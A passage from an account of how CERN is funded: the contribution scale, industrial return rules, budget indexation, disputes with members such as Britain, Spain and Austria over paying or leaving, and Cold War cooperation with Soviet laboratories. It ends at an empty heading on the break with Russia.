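The shares of France, Italy, Spain and Greece have all fallen since 2010, with Greece's dropping from 1.93 to 1.01 per cent after its long depression. None of them had to ask for a reduction, because the formula lowered their shares as their incomes fell behind those of the other members. The four largest payers now cover 58 per cent, down from 76 per cent under the first table of 1953, so CERN depends less on any one of them.

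The Council votes on the scale of contributions but has little to decide. According to CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twelfth Session of the Council* (2023), it approved the 2024 percentages, "thereby confirming the correctness of the calculation". This is a considerable advantage, because countries that share a cost can easily spend years arguing about who should pay how much, and CERN's members can use a statistical office's figures to settle it.

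### Exceptions, newcomers and unpaid bills

The Council can make two exceptions to the formula, each with the support of two-thirds of all members. It may cap the percentage that any one member has to pay towards a programme. The Convention gives no figure for this cap, and once the Council has set one, any participant in that programme can block a change by voting against it. The Council may also reduce a member's contribution because of special circumstances, in particular a low income per person.

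When one country pays less, the others normally pay more. After the Russian invasion of 2022, the Council waived the second half of that year's contribution from Ukraine, an Associate Member State, and spread the missing 500,000 francs over the Member States in proportion to their shares. It then waived Ukraine's whole contribution for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the Member States covered the gap each time. Germany's part of the 500,000 francs would have been about 100,000, so this relief was easy to grant. Relief for a country the size of Italy would cost the other Member States far more.

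A country that joins late must make a special payment towards what CERN has already built. The money reduces the other members' contributions, so in effect the newcomer buys a part of the existing machines from the countries that paid for them. Without this rule, a government could save money by staying out until the expensive construction was over. The Council sets the payment, and it can also let a country work up to its full contribution. Romania paid 35 per cent of its calculated share in 2011, while it was still a candidate.

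A member loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined. A country that had always paid on time and then stopped paying would keep its vote for two years and lose it in the third. The loss is automatic, so the other members do not have to decide whether to punish another member, and the vote returns as soon as the debt falls below the limit. Two-thirds of all members can restore it earlier if the country could not help falling behind and agrees to a repayment plan.

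The penalty is probably too weak to make an unwilling government pay, because one vote in 25 is not worth tens of millions of francs a year. But the penalty does prevent a country that pays nothing from helping to decide how to spend other members' money. In worse cases, the other members can expel the country.

### Getting some of the money back

Governments also look at how much of their contribution returns to their own firms. CERN's purchases came to 633 million francs in 2025, including some made for the experiments with outside money, according to its *Annual Procurement Report 2025*. The Convention gives members no right to any of these contracts, but CERN tries to spread them among members through its procurement rules.

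The main measure is the industrial return coefficient, which is a country's share of CERN's spending on supplies over the past four years divided by its share of contributions over the same period. A country that pays 5 per cent of the budget and receives 2 per cent of the spending on supplies has a coefficient of 0.4. CERN calls a country "well balanced" at 1.0 or above and "poorly balanced" below that.

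For the year from March 2026, CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists only seven of the 25 Member States as well balanced: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Germany and Britain, the two largest payers, both have return coefficients below 1.0. The label makes this look worse than it is, because the coefficients compare shares of a fixed total. When French and Swiss firms win more than their countries' share, firms elsewhere must win less. All the members could be well balanced at once only if contracts matched contributions almost exactly.

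CERN has two ways of helping firms from poorly balanced countries. One is the alignment rule, which applies to supply contracts above 100,000 francs. Suppose a French firm makes the lowest bid, at 1 million francs, and a firm from Britain, which is poorly balanced, bids 1.1 million. The British bid is within 20 per cent of the lowest. If it is also one of the next two lowest bids, and no bidder from a poorly balanced country is cheaper, the British firm may take the contract by matching the French price of 1 million. Eligibility depends on where the goods come from, and a bid qualifies if at least 60 per cent of the contract's value originates in poorly balanced states.

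The alignment rule costs CERN little on any one contract, but the French firm lost the contract despite offering the best price. If this happens often enough, firms in well-balanced countries may stop bidding, leaving CERN with fewer low prices for others to match.

The other method is limited tendering, in which CERN invites only firms from countries with very low returns, if there are enough of them to compete. Lara, CERN's head of procurement, describes the drawbacks in *Proposed changes to the Procurement Rules*. Under the system she was discussing, a country qualified only while its coefficient was below 0.4. As fewer countries fell below that level, competition fell and prices risked rising. She also describes a "yo-yo effect", in which a country whose firms had won enough to pass 0.4 could fall back below it because CERN could no longer contact them.

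CERN now keeps a list of the twelve least balanced states, counting associate members, so the pool of countries no longer shrinks as returns improve. In 2026 the list includes Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway.

CERN treats long-term services on its site, such as cleaning and maintenance, separately. For these services, a country counts as well balanced at only 0.4, presumably because firms near Geneva have an advantage that no rule could remove. France and Switzerland are also well balanced on this measure.

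In practice, CERN aims only to have no more than three countries with a coefficient below 0.4 for supplies. In 2025 there were two, Norway and Israel. A member whose firms win very little can expect some help, but it has no guarantee of contracts that match its contribution, so a government that joined mainly for the contracts would often be disappointed.

The members have also given up some control over purchasing. In June 2024 the Council unanimously raised the contract values above which CERN has to use its slower procedures. As a result, 65 purchases in 2025 took about three months each, compared with an average of nine months for a full tender.

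### Who decides how much CERN spends

The Convention has a formula for each country's share of the budget but not for the total. The Council sets the total every year at whatever level its members will accept, so most of the serious arguments about money at CERN are about how large the budget should be.

In practice, the members usually start from last year's figure and adjust it for rising costs, using an index that CERN calculates mainly from salaries and the price of materials. According to CERN's *Cost-Variation index*, the salary part follows the cost of living in Geneva and the real pay of civil servants in Switzerland and ten other Member States. Pay at CERN thus tends to move with pay in the ministries that fund it. The materials part follows the prices of equipment, energy and other goods and services.

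The Council can decline to apply the index to the members' contributions, as it did for 2009, when the index was unexpectedly high. The management then suggested a compromise in CERN's *Proposal for future arrangements for the indexation of the Member States' Contributions* (2009). Contributions would follow the index, but would not rise by more than 2 per cent a year or fall below the previous year's level. The upper limit matched the inflation targets of European central banks, and the lower one protected CERN if prices fell. The Council adopted this "corridor" for 2010 to 2012 and later extended it.

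The corridor works well when inflation is low. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session of the Council* (2025) records that the index for 2026 was 0.39 per cent and that contributions rose by the same percentage. The corridor worked badly for 2023. Materials had become 15 per cent more expensive and the overall index was 8.87 per cent, but the corridor limited the increase in contributions to 2 per cent. On contributions of roughly 1.2 billion francs, the gap between the index and the increase was about 80 million francs a year.

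CERN closed the gap by combining a staff levy, savings and larger contributions from governments. Staff accepted a levy of 2.5 per cent on their basic salaries for 2023 in return for five extra days of leave. The management planned savings up to 2032. In June 2023 the Member and Associate Member States agreed to pay an additional 73.8 million francs, the sum they had been unable to settle in December. Under the corridor, governments had avoided an automatic increase, but they still had to choose between paying more and getting less physics.

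Over a longer period, the members have increased their contributions only slowly. The total rose from 1,112 million francs in 2010 to 1,232 million in 2026, an increase of less than 11 per cent. Nearly half of the increase comes from the five countries that have joined since 2010. The twenty older members together pay only about 6 per cent more in francs than in 2010, although the rise is larger in euros because the euro has fallen considerably against the franc.

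The Council can also lower members' contributions. In September 2010, after members had asked for savings, it approved a plan that cut contributions by 135 million francs over five years, according to Photonics Media's *CERN Approves Revised Plan* (2010).

A government that wants to pay less can ask for special treatment, but two-thirds of the members must agree, and most of them would have to make up the difference. Otherwise it has to persuade them to cut the whole budget. At its 2026 share, Britain would have to get the Council to cut total contributions by about 66 million francs to save 10 million.

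## Members that refused to pay, left or threatened to leave

A government that cannot persuade the other members to cut the budget can still pay less by staying out of a new programme or by leaving CERN. Two members have left. Britain never has, but it refused to pay for an accelerator in 1968 and threatened to leave in the 1980s.

### The rules for leaving

Under Article XII of CERN's Convention, a member can leave by writing to the President of the Council, and need not give a reason. Its membership ends at the close of the financial year after the one in which it gave notice. The financial year is the calendar year, so a country that gave notice in March 2027 would keep paying until 31 December 2028. It would have to stay longer if it had joined a programme whose minimum period had not ended.

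No member could give notice of withdrawal during the Convention's first seven years, which kept the founders in until September 1961, when the Proton Synchrotron was already running. A country that leaves also gives up its share of what it has paid for, because if CERN ever closes, Article XIV divides any surplus only among the states that are members at the time.

Under Article XIII, two-thirds of all members can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations. CERN must dissolve if it has fewer than five members, and the members can also agree to dissolve it at any time. The five-member minimum matters little in practice now. If Germany, Britain, France and Italy all left, CERN would still have 21 members, but it could hardly run the LHC on the remaining 42 per cent of contributions.

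### Yugoslavia and Spain

CERN's original Convention made leaving quicker. A country that gave notice in the first nine months of a year left at the end of that year. No country could give notice until the Convention's seven-year bar ended on 29 September 1961. Yugoslavia left in 1961, so it must have given notice almost immediately, unless the other members let it go early. Money was presumably the reason, since Yugoslavia was one of the two poorest founders and other states had paid part of its contribution until the end of 1956. Yugoslavia never rejoined, although two of its successor states, Serbia and Slovenia, are now members.

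Spain joined on 1 January 1961 and soon asked to pay less. According to CERN's *Spain quits*, the other members reduced its contribution by 50 per cent for 1964, 35 per cent for 1965 and 20 per cent for 1966. In September 1966, Spain asked for a 35 per cent reduction from 1967 onwards. The Finance Committee refused. It had agreed to help a new member work up to its full share, but Spain now wanted a discount with no end date, and other governments would presumably have asked for the same.

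Spain gave notice in August 1968 that it would leave. It then asked the Council to suspend the notice while it looked for a way to stay. In June 1969 it wrote that it had not found one. Its membership had legally ended on 31 December 1968, which is why some accounts date its departure to 1968 and others to 1969.

Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982) reports that Spain had left because it could not afford its share of a budget that was rising to pay for the Super Proton Synchrotron. That cannot be quite right, since the members did not approve that machine until 1971. The Intersecting Storage Rings, which the Council approved in 1965, are a more likely cause. The article more convincingly attributes Spain's return to CERN's plan to build its next collider on a budget that would stay flat, after inflation, for four years. Spain rejoined in 1983 and set up a national programme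 for particle physics the same year.

### Rival sites for the 300 GeV accelerator

CERN could do without Yugoslavia's and Spain's money. The dispute over the accelerator that became the Super Proton Synchrotron was more dangerous because it set the largest contributors against one another. *The difficult decision, taken in the 1960s, to construct a 3-400GeV proton synchrotron* (Pestre, 1992) gives the fullest account.

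By the end of 1964 CERN had a design for a 300 GeV ring, with more than ten times the energy of the Proton Synchrotron. Nearly everyone assumed it would be built in another country. The engineers wanted to build it on the surface, and the Geneva site was too narrow. Governments also expected the host to gain prestige and industrial contracts, and nine of the thirteen members offered sites.

The Council tried to choose the site on technical grounds. It appointed a panel of three respected delegates from the Netherlands, Denmark and Switzerland, which had not offered sites. The panel scored the candidates on construction, operation and living conditions, using measures such as the volume of rock to be dug out. In December 1967 it reported that the French and Italian sites each had the best mark in two of the three categories, and that the Greek site was last in all of them. Every government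 except France's sent in criticisms. Belgium's delegation pointed out that adding up marks for the hardness of the ground, the climate and the housing involved a good deal of subjective judgment. The Council noted the report but did not use it.

Germany caused the next delay. In November 1967 a committee advising its government on atomic energy asked CERN to rethink the design, because the director of a rival laboratory near Chicago had announced a cheaper and more powerful machine. CERN replied that the two projects' costs differed by at most 15 per cent, and the Germans had accepted this answer by the spring.

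Pestre thinks the episode mattered more than its brevity suggests. Until then, members had objected to CERN's projects because of their cost and had left the engineering to CERN. Many Council delegates had held their posts for well over a decade and acted more as the laboratory's advocates at home than as its supervisors. Particle physicists were a minority on the German committee, which also included industrialists and officials. The committee wanted tighter control of spending, and it wanted each country to receive contracts in proportion to its contribution. Germany's own delegates could no longer be sure what position they would have to take.

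### Britain refuses

On 20 June 1968 the British delegate, Brian Flowers, told the Council that his government would not take part. In the statement, reproduced in Hansard (1968), the government called the project "well conceived" but said that the expense was not justified given Britain's other commitments. Flowers added, in a personal capacity, that he regretted the decision and hoped the others would go ahead.

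The government defended itself in a Commons debate (Hansard, 1968). The accelerator would cost about £175 million, of which Britain would pay £39 million to £44 million, depending on how many other countries joined. Shirley Williams, the minister who replied, accepted the scientific case. But Britain had recently devalued the pound, which made the project more expensive, and its science budget was growing more slowly than the government's scientific advisers had assumed when they backed the plan. High-energy physics already took about a fifth of that budget, and researchers in fields such as molecular biology and radio astronomy also wanted more money.

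British particle physicists had expected this and had offered to pay for the accelerator themselves. They would cut spending on British accelerators and university grants from £11.7 million to £6 million a year and give the difference to the new machine. Annual spending on the field would hardly change, going from £18.6 million in 1968–69 to £19.2 million five years later. Williams called the plan imaginative but said that it would be hard to scale back the two national laboratories. The plan would also leave the country's particle physicists dependent on machines abroad unless the new one was built at the British site.

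Opposition MPs were more concerned about Europe. Britain was trying to join the Common Market and had promised technological cooperation. Peter Kirk, a Conservative, said that at a meeting in Bonn other Europeans had attacked Britain over the decision, and that he and his colleagues could offer no defence.

Britain could refuse to pay for the new machine without leaving CERN, because the 1953 Convention allowed "supplementary" programmes that members did not have to pay for. It kept paying for the existing laboratory and the Intersecting Storage Rings. None of the other countries wanted to cover the British share, so they asked CERN for a cheaper machine.

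### Adams's cheaper plan

By June 1969 John Adams, the British engineer who had built the Proton Synchrotron, had reduced the cost of the proposed accelerator from 1,776 million to 1,335 million Swiss francs, mainly by planning to start at 200 GeV and go to 300 GeV later. By December, Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland were willing to pay, and their ministers planned to meet in Geneva in January 1970 to choose the site.

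Germany had announced that its cabinet would reconsider whether to take part at all if the others did not choose its site, at Drensteinfurt in Westphalia. Other governments were bargaining too. Pestre cites a book according to which France agreed to support the Belgian site if Belgium bought French Mirage fighters. A few days before the meeting to choose the site, Germany asked the Swiss hosts to postpone it, apparently because it had realised that Drensteinfurt would lose. The meeting never took place.

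CERN now had six members that wanted the accelerator but could not agree where to put it, and six that had not committed themselves. Adams thought the split could destroy the organisation. In February 1970 he proposed a smaller ring next to the existing laboratory, with only half its magnets at first. It would reach 150 GeV, and CERN could add the other magnets when it had the money. By March he put the extra cost at 750 million francs over eight years, compared with 1,431 million for the earlier plan at the same prices.

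The engineers saved more money by moving the ring about 30 metres underground, so that it needed only a few buildings on the surface. They also decided to feed it from the Proton Synchrotron, which saved about 200 million francs. CERN had considered both the Geneva area and the use of the older machine in 1966 but rejected them, the latter partly because it would save little. Colin Ramm, a CERN division head, had argued for Geneva since 1961 but found few supporters. The geology had not changed since then, but hardly anyone at CERN had wanted to choose Geneva while governments hoped to host the machine themselves.

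The plan would cut the existing laboratory's annual budget from 330 million to 290 million francs over four years, so that the two budgets together would grow by only about 4 per cent a year. CERN's physicists accepted the proposed site but not the proposed energy, because the American machine was due to reach 400 GeV in 1972. They asked for at least 300 GeV and the largest ring that would fit on the site. The final design had a diameter of 2.2 kilometres, and the machine reached 400 GeV in June 1976.

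One purpose of the new proposal, according to Europhysics News (1970), was to attract all the members back. On 4 December 1970 Margaret Thatcher, the education and science secretary in the Conservative government elected that summer, announced that Britain would join. According to Hansard (1970), she said the money would come from the existing civil science budget, much as the physicists had offered in 1968. It is hard to separate the effect of the lower cost from that of the election. But the physicists' enthusiasm can't have been decisive, because they had been just as keen when the previous government refused.

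Britain wanted every member to take part, so the Council suspended its December session until February 1971. The Netherlands, Norway and Sweden then also joined the project, and the Council approved it. Denmark and Greece had stayed out when the Council voted, so what Europhysics News (1976) later wrote, that the plan had reunited the members, was almost true.

### The amendments of 1971

The Council drafted changes to the Convention in 1967, when it still expected to have a second laboratory in another country. Every member had to accept the changes in writing, so they came into force only on 17 January 1971, a month before the vote on the accelerator.

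The original Convention made the whole basic programme compulsory and let members stay out of anything beyond it. Under the amended version, each member states in writing which programmes it will join, pays only for those, and normally votes only on those. It must join at least one programme within the basic programme, which in 1971 meant the work of the existing laboratory with its two original accelerators. The new accelerator was to become part of the basic programme once it was running. The Council could then drop the older machines from the basic programme, but any country taking part in them could block this by voting against it.

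Denmark could therefore decline to take part in the new accelerator in February 1971, pay nothing towards it and remain a full member through its share in the old ones. The other members could not later exclude it from the core by declaring the old accelerators obsolete.

The amendments also protected the countries that did join a programme. The Council can set a minimum period of participation and a limit on spending during that period. Any participant can then veto a change to either. A government that joins therefore knows the most it will have to pay and that its partners cannot withdraw partway through construction. The members also made leaving CERN itself slower by replacing the old nine-month rule with the present one.

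Another change required a two-thirds vote for the budget instead of a simple majority. Pestre regards this as a concession to governments. He finds it remarkable that they did not ask for a veto, given that they had insisted on stricter rules in Europe's new space organisations.

### Britain threatens to leave

The quarrel of the 1980s was about CERN's ordinary running costs, which members must pay even if they opt out of a particular programme. In 1984 two British science funding bodies asked John Kendrew, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, to review the country's spending on particle physics. His committee included no particle physicists, but the particle physicist Christopher Llewellyn Smith advised it.

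The immediate cause was an increase of nearly a third in the British subscription. Physics Today's *British particle physicists reject proposed cuts for CERN* quotes CERN's Director-General, Herwig Schopper, as explaining that a revision of the scale of contributions had added about 15 per cent and the fall of the pound against the franc another 15. Britain paid CERN from the general budget of its Science and Engineering Research Council, so chemists and biologists lost money whenever the pound fell. Schopper thought Britain should pay from a separate budget, as many other members did.

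Kendrew's report, published in June 1985, praised the science at length but recommended cutting British spending on particle physics, including the CERN subscription, by at least 25 per cent by 1991. The committee wanted Britain to stay until CERN finished its new collider, LEP, in 1989. After that, the committee wanted Britain to remain only at a significantly lower cost (Hansard, 1985).

In a reply published the same day, Llewellyn Smith argued that cutting Britain's contribution by a quarter amounted to cutting CERN's whole budget by a quarter, because there was no prospect of much new money from other countries by 1991. Britain was paying 128.2 million francs, 16.8 per cent of the total (Hansard, 1988). To save Britain about 32 million francs a year, CERN would have had to cut its budget by about 190 million, whereas it would have lost only 128 million if Britain had left. CERN's managers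 therefore had reason to prefer losing Britain to accepting its terms. A British delegate who attended the Council that June found no support for drastic cuts.

Britain then proposed a review of CERN itself, hoping to find savings for every member. In April 1986 the Council's President gave the job to the French physicist Anatole Abragam, who was known to be sceptical of big science. His seven-member committee included the head of Olivetti, an executive from Norsk Hydro, a management consultant and a former Spanish finance minister.

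According to *Abragam and Rubbia reports chart future for CERN* (Physics Today, 1987), the committee's interim report gave Britain only part of what it wanted. The committee refused to recommend a smaller budget because it thought a cut would endanger CERN. It was much harder on the management. Only 402 of some 3,500 staff had left between 1980 and 1985, their average age was over 45, and visiting physicists complained that technical support had become poor. The committee proposed that 300 to 500 people should leave early, that promotion should depend on merit, and that technicians should move to the Swiss and French social security systems. Turney noted in *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings* that none of these proposals produced the cash that might persuade Britain to stay. In the short run they would cost more, since CERN would have to pay people to leave.

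Britain kept up the pressure for another eighteen months. In June 1988 the Council agreed to an early-retirement scheme and a new way of calculating contributions that would lower Britain's, mainly at Italy's expense. Britain wanted the new method to apply from the start of 1989. Kenneth Baker, the education and science secretary, told Parliament that he would not announce a decision on membership until there was progress on the date, according to Hansard.

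He gave way before the other members did. On 15 December 1988 Britain said it would stay, even though the new method would start only in 1990. By then, according to Physics Today, CERN had granted 230 early departures, planned to reduce its staff to 2,950 by the end of 1996, and set up a committee to represent its users. The Council had rejected the separate social security arrangements for technicians, which CERN's management strongly opposed.

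The effect on Britain's bill is harder to judge. In constant prices, Britain's payments fell by 23 per cent, from £69.0 million in 1987–88 to an estimated £53.1 million in 1990–91 (Hansard, 1991). That is close to Kendrew's target, but 1987–88 was an unusually expensive year. Measured from 1986–87, the fall is only 9 per cent, and exchange rates probably account for some of it. *Currency jitters hit joint work in Europe* (Times Higher Education, 1996) reported that by January 1996 the head of Britain's research councils was warning that currency movements were making CERN unaffordable again.

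### Austria changes its mind

On 7 May 2009 Austria's science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that his country would leave CERN at the end of 2010. Austria was paying about €16 million a year, a little over 2 per cent of the members' contributions. Hahn's ministry said this took 70 per cent of its money for international cooperation in the natural sciences. The ministry wanted to spend the money on research grants and five smaller projects, including the European Southern Observatory and an X-ray laser in Hamburg.

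The LHC was due to start its experiments that autumn, so Austria would have left just as the machine it had helped pay for began to produce results. Physicists wrote letters of protest and started a petition, which had 32,461 signatures within a fortnight (Spiegel and Ellmeier, 2009, *Hahn’s False Move*). CERN's Director-General went to Vienna on 11 May and agreed to further talks.

Domestic politics kept Austria in CERN before the talks reached a result, and CERN made no concessions. Leaving required a unanimous cabinet vote, and on 18 May the chancellor, Werner Faymann, said that his party's ministers would not support it, as Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009) reports. Hahn also faced opposition within his own party, the other member of the coalition. The governor of Lower Austria, one of that party's most powerful figures, feared for a planned cancer treatment centre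 that needed CERN's help. US Embassy Vienna's *Austrian Government Scraps Plan to Leave CERN* (2009) adds that critics put the cost of leaving at about €100 million, mainly for Austria's share of the LHC and for the pensions and health insurance of Austrian staff. If they were right, Austria would have needed more than six years to recover the money.

### What a threat could win

The size of a member's contribution explains part of the difference between these cases. CERN would have lost about a sixth of its income if Britain had left in 1988, but only a fiftieth if Austria had left. Germany was also a large contributor, though, and its 1970 threat over Drensteinfurt failed completely.

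Germany and Britain also made different kinds of demands. Germany wanted something that only one country could have, so every other country with a site had a reason to refuse. Britain mostly asked for a cheaper accelerator and a better-run laboratory, which other finance ministries also wanted. In 1985, for example, the German research minister also called on CERN to streamline its operations. Britain met the most resistance when it asked for a new division of the costs, because Italy would have to pay more, and Britain had to wait for that change.

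None of these governments could easily carry out its threat to leave. A government that left would have to overrule its own particle physicists and abandon machines it had already paid for, and it would save nothing for at least a year. Britain could get more by staying and being difficult, and both Britain and Germany were difficult again when the members had to fund the LHC.

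## Work with the Soviet bloc and the break with Russia

No country in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, belonged to CERN during the Cold War. But CERN's physicists exchanged visits with Soviet colleagues from 1960, and from 1968 they ran experiments together at an accelerator south of Moscow. Article VIII of CERN's Convention allowed this by letting the Council co-operate with outside organisations if two-thirds of all members agree. Countries that co-operated this way paid no regular contribution and had no vote, so Russia had no say when the Council decided to end Russia's agreement with CERN.

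### The Soviet counterpart at Dubna

Soviet delegates informally raised the idea of joining CERN at a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in 1955, and CERN turned them down. Its official reason was that it was too busy getting started to admit anyone for at least two years. But physicists from France and Yugoslavia, both member states, were encouraging Poland to join. Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto explain in *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* that these mixed messages made Soviet officials suspect an attempt to divide the Eastern bloc.

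In November 1955 Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the Soviet ministry responsible for nuclear weapons, argued for a separate Eastern laboratory. He believed that Washington had arranged CERN's creation and would use its results. He also thought the communist countries could pay for equipment and still lose access to it in the event of "possible complications". With their own laboratory, they could sign an exchange agreement with CERN and keep their own machines. Vannikov was wrong about who had founded CERN, but his worry about access was reasonable, as Russian physicists later found.

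Eleven communist states founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) on 26 March 1956. They included China, North Korea and Mongolia as well as the Soviet Union's European allies. The institute is at Dubna, 130 kilometres from Moscow. CERN's founders built everything from scratch, but according to IAEA Bulletin's *Dubna*, the Soviet government gave JINR two existing research institutes. One of them was completing a 10 GeV proton synchrotron, which became the world's most powerful accelerator in 1957. The founding delegates voted against putting "Eastern" in the name and proposed "International", but the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party chose "Joint".

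In 1957 Marian Danysz, a Polish physicist and one of Dubna's first two vice-directors, suggested exchanges with CERN. Little happened until his colleague Nikolai Bogolubov raised the matter again in February 1959. CERN's archivists record that the Council approved the plan that December, after every delegation had agreed to exchanges "provided they were reciprocal". Three physicists from Dubna arrived in Geneva in July 1960. Two physicists and an accelerator expert went from CERN to Dubna seven months later, according to Lock's *Collaboration CERN-JINR (Dubna) and CERN-USSR 1955-1975* (1975).

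The numbers were tiny, but the visits gave the two laboratories a routine to build on. In 1967 their leaders began a series of meetings about future accelerators, and American physicists joined in 1969. CERN and Dubna also started a joint summer school. The first was in Finland, which then belonged to neither organisation but was on good terms with both, according to Europhysics News.

### The Serpukhov agreement

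In October 1967 a new Soviet accelerator near Serpukhov reached 76 GeV, a world record and nearly three times the energy of CERN's Proton Synchrotron. It belonged to the Institute for High Energy Physics, a Soviet national laboratory separate from Dubna. CERN's members were still arguing about where to put their own 300 GeV machine, so Serpukhov was the quickest way for European physicists to reach higher energies. Bryan Montague, who led CERN's work on particle separators, had pointed out in 1965 that Serpukhov might also let them start work at these energies before the Americans, whose planned 200 GeV accelerator was years away.

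CERN's Director-General, Victor Weisskopf, first discussed the idea with Anatoly Logunov, the director of the Serpukhov institute, on a Volga boat trip in 1964. France, whose President de Gaulle wanted closer relations with Moscow, signed its own agreement first. In 1966 it agreed to supply Serpukhov with a large bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles that cameras photograph. CERN signed with the Soviet State Committee for atomic energy on 4 July 1967, three months before the accelerator reached its record.

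CERN promised to design, build, install and start up a fast ejection system and a radio-frequency separator. The ejection system kicks protons out of the ring in short bursts so that they strike a target outside it. The separator uses rapidly alternating fields to pick out one kind of particle from the mixture coming off the target, which provides the clean beams that bubble chambers need. The Serpukhov institute's vice-director had taken an interest in the separator within a month of its first use at CERN.

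In return, physicists from CERN and its Member States could run experiments at Serpukhov in joint teams with Soviet physicists. The teams could use electronic detectors there or analyse film from the bubble chambers. A committee supervised the programme and reported to the two directors. It had six scientists from each side, so neither could outvote the other. Its authority covered only the joint work, and the Soviet government still owned and ran the accelerator. The agreement was due to last five years from the time CERN's equipment first worked satisfactorily.

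Some people at CERN doubted that the physics would justify the expense. Gilberto Bernardini, an Italian member of the Scientific Policy Committee, called the project "of a political rather than scientific nature" and thought he would have trouble persuading his government to pay for it.

The first joint experiment suggests he was too pessimistic. CERN sent its detectors in July 1968, a month before Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The invasion raised doubts about scientific exchange with the Soviet Union, but the experiment went ahead. When the two groups published their first results in 1969, Physics Today noted that this was the first time Western and Soviet scientists had worked on one instrument with apparatus from both sides.

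The team then measured cross-sections, which express how likely two particles are to interact. For most of the particles they studied, the cross-section stayed constant above 30 GeV, but for positive kaons it rose by a few per cent. According to CERN Courier's *Forty years of high-energy physics in Protvino* (2003), later measurements at CERN and at Fermilab, the American laboratory near Chicago, showed a similar rise for all hadrons. Physicists named the rise the Serpukhov effect.

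The ejection system and separator, CERN's most expensive contribution, took much longer than the detectors. At one point about 100 people from CERN, including wives and children, were living in Protvino, the institute's town. The complete beam first ran in May and June 1972. By then Serpukhov had lost the energy record to the new American machine, which had reached 200 GeV on 1 March. Lock says CERN's engineers still learned a good deal that they could use on the Super Proton Synchrotron.

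### Export licences and travel

The Western allies used a committee called CoCom to limit what their firms could sell to the Soviet bloc, partly to stop Soviet engineers from copying Western technology. CERN needed export licences for equipment it sent east. Swiss officials were helpful. For one shipment to Dubna, the Swiss representative accepted CERN's argument that the foreign components hardly counted because most of the value lay in CERN's own development and assembly work.

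The shipment to Serpukhov in 1968 contained 22 commercial components from six countries. CERN asked the governments concerned for permission, and the European governments gave it. The United States blocked a laser and some similar equipment, so the Serpukhov staff had to find substitutes.

Washington objected more strongly when a British company, International Computers Limited, wanted to sell Serpukhov two large computers for more than £5 million. *Investigating CERN's Science Diplomacy in the Midst of the Cold War* describes serious friction between Britain and the United States, in which the CIA became involved. The British prime minister raised the matter with President Nixon in December 1970. The following July he told Parliament that the Americans had withdrawn their objection and that the contract would restrict the computers to peaceful uses (Hansard, 1971). Western governments thus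 treated particle physics as harmless in itself but remained wary of the computers and lasers it needed.

The main obstacle on the Soviet side was travel, because citizens needed the state's permission to go abroad and the authorities could choose whom to send. According to T-invariant's *Why Russia has failed to maintain relations with CERN* (2024), people at CERN long remembered the first Soviet delegation, in 1959, for its caviar and for a silent "expert" who followed the scientists everywhere.

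Between 1968 and 1975, about 50 Soviet scientists a year came to CERN, and about 90 a year went from CERN and its Member States to the Soviet Union. Part of the difference is that the accelerator was at Serpukhov. Lock wrote that visas had become routine by 1975. But he worked on the exchanges himself and showed his draft to a colleague from Dubna, so he is unlikely to have said much about the people who never received permission.

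### Soviet teams in Geneva

By the mid-1970s CERN had the more attractive machines. Soviet physicists wanted to use its Intersecting Storage Rings and the coming Super Proton Synchrotron, and this time CERN asked them to contribute money and equipment. It also waited to see how the East-West negotiations that led to the Helsinki summit would turn out. On 10 July 1975 CERN and the Soviet side signed a protocol that opened CERN's accelerators to joint experiments. For the time being, Soviet institutes could take part in only one electronic experiment at CERN at a time, though individual visits and the sharing of film continued.

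Dubna did not need a protocol. Its physicists had already proposed an experiment for the Super Proton Synchrotron with colleagues from CERN, Munich, Rome and Saclay, and the usual committees had approved it. Lock thought this was because CERN and Dubna were both international organisations, whereas the Serpukhov institute answered to a Soviet state committee. Nearly fifty years later, the Council again treated Dubna differently from Russia's national institutes.

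The one serious proposal for shared ownership across the Cold War divide came in 1974, when Robert Wilson, Fermilab's director, suggested merging CERN, Fermilab and the Serpukhov institute into a World Physics Institute under a "super-council". Physicists had also discussed a world accelerator for years, but no government took up either idea. Hof and colleagues see the obstacle as political. Governments wanted the advantages of their own leading accelerator, and bilateral agreements let their physicists use accelerators elsewhere without giving up those advantages.

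In the late 1970s, the Soviet authorities imprisoned the physicist and human rights activist Yuri Orlov, and CERN staff questioned whether work with Soviet institutes should go on. The exchanges continued, both then and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In 1983 they expanded to several more Soviet institutes, in Moscow, Leningrad and Novosibirsk. Physicists from Serpukhov worked on several experiments at the Super Proton Synchrotron and later on DELPHI, one of the detectors at LEP. Andrei Seryakov, a St Petersburg physicist who has written about CERN's history, told T-invariant that the Soviet Union took part in only two collaborations at the start of the 1980s, but that its physicists were "on every corner" by the end of the decade.

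### Enlargement after 1989

When communist rule ended, Eastern European countries could join CERN instead of working with it from outside. Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania all joined, and East Germany had already entered by uniting with West Germany in 1990. CERN therefore now includes all of the Soviet Union's 1989 Warsaw Pact allies, as well as Estonia, which was then part of the Soviet Union. Their physicists could have kept visiting under exchange agreements, but membership also gave their firms access to contracts and their governments a vote, including a veto over new members.

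The Council made the Soviet Union an observer on 1 November 1991, less than two months before the country ceased to exist, and Russia kept the status. Observers can attend parts of the Council's meetings but cannot vote. CERN's *Russian Federation* lists agreements of 1996 and 2002 under which Russia contributed to building the LHC. The Serpukhov institute, for example, helped design and make magnets that steer beams in and out of the machine. From 2006 Russia also shared the running costs of the four large LHC experiments.

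Russia applied for associate membership in 2012 but withdrew the application in 2018 to seek full membership. It settled for a new five-year co-operation agreement, which took effect on 1 December 2019. Seryakov attributes this to industrial return. Full membership would have required a large cash contribution, and he says CERN had no orders of a similar size to offer Russian firms because Western European firms already had them. Under a co-operation agreement, Russia could spend the money at home on equipment and send the equipment to Geneva, much as the United States does. This arrangement suited Russia financially as long as the Council was willing to renew it.

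### The break with Russia

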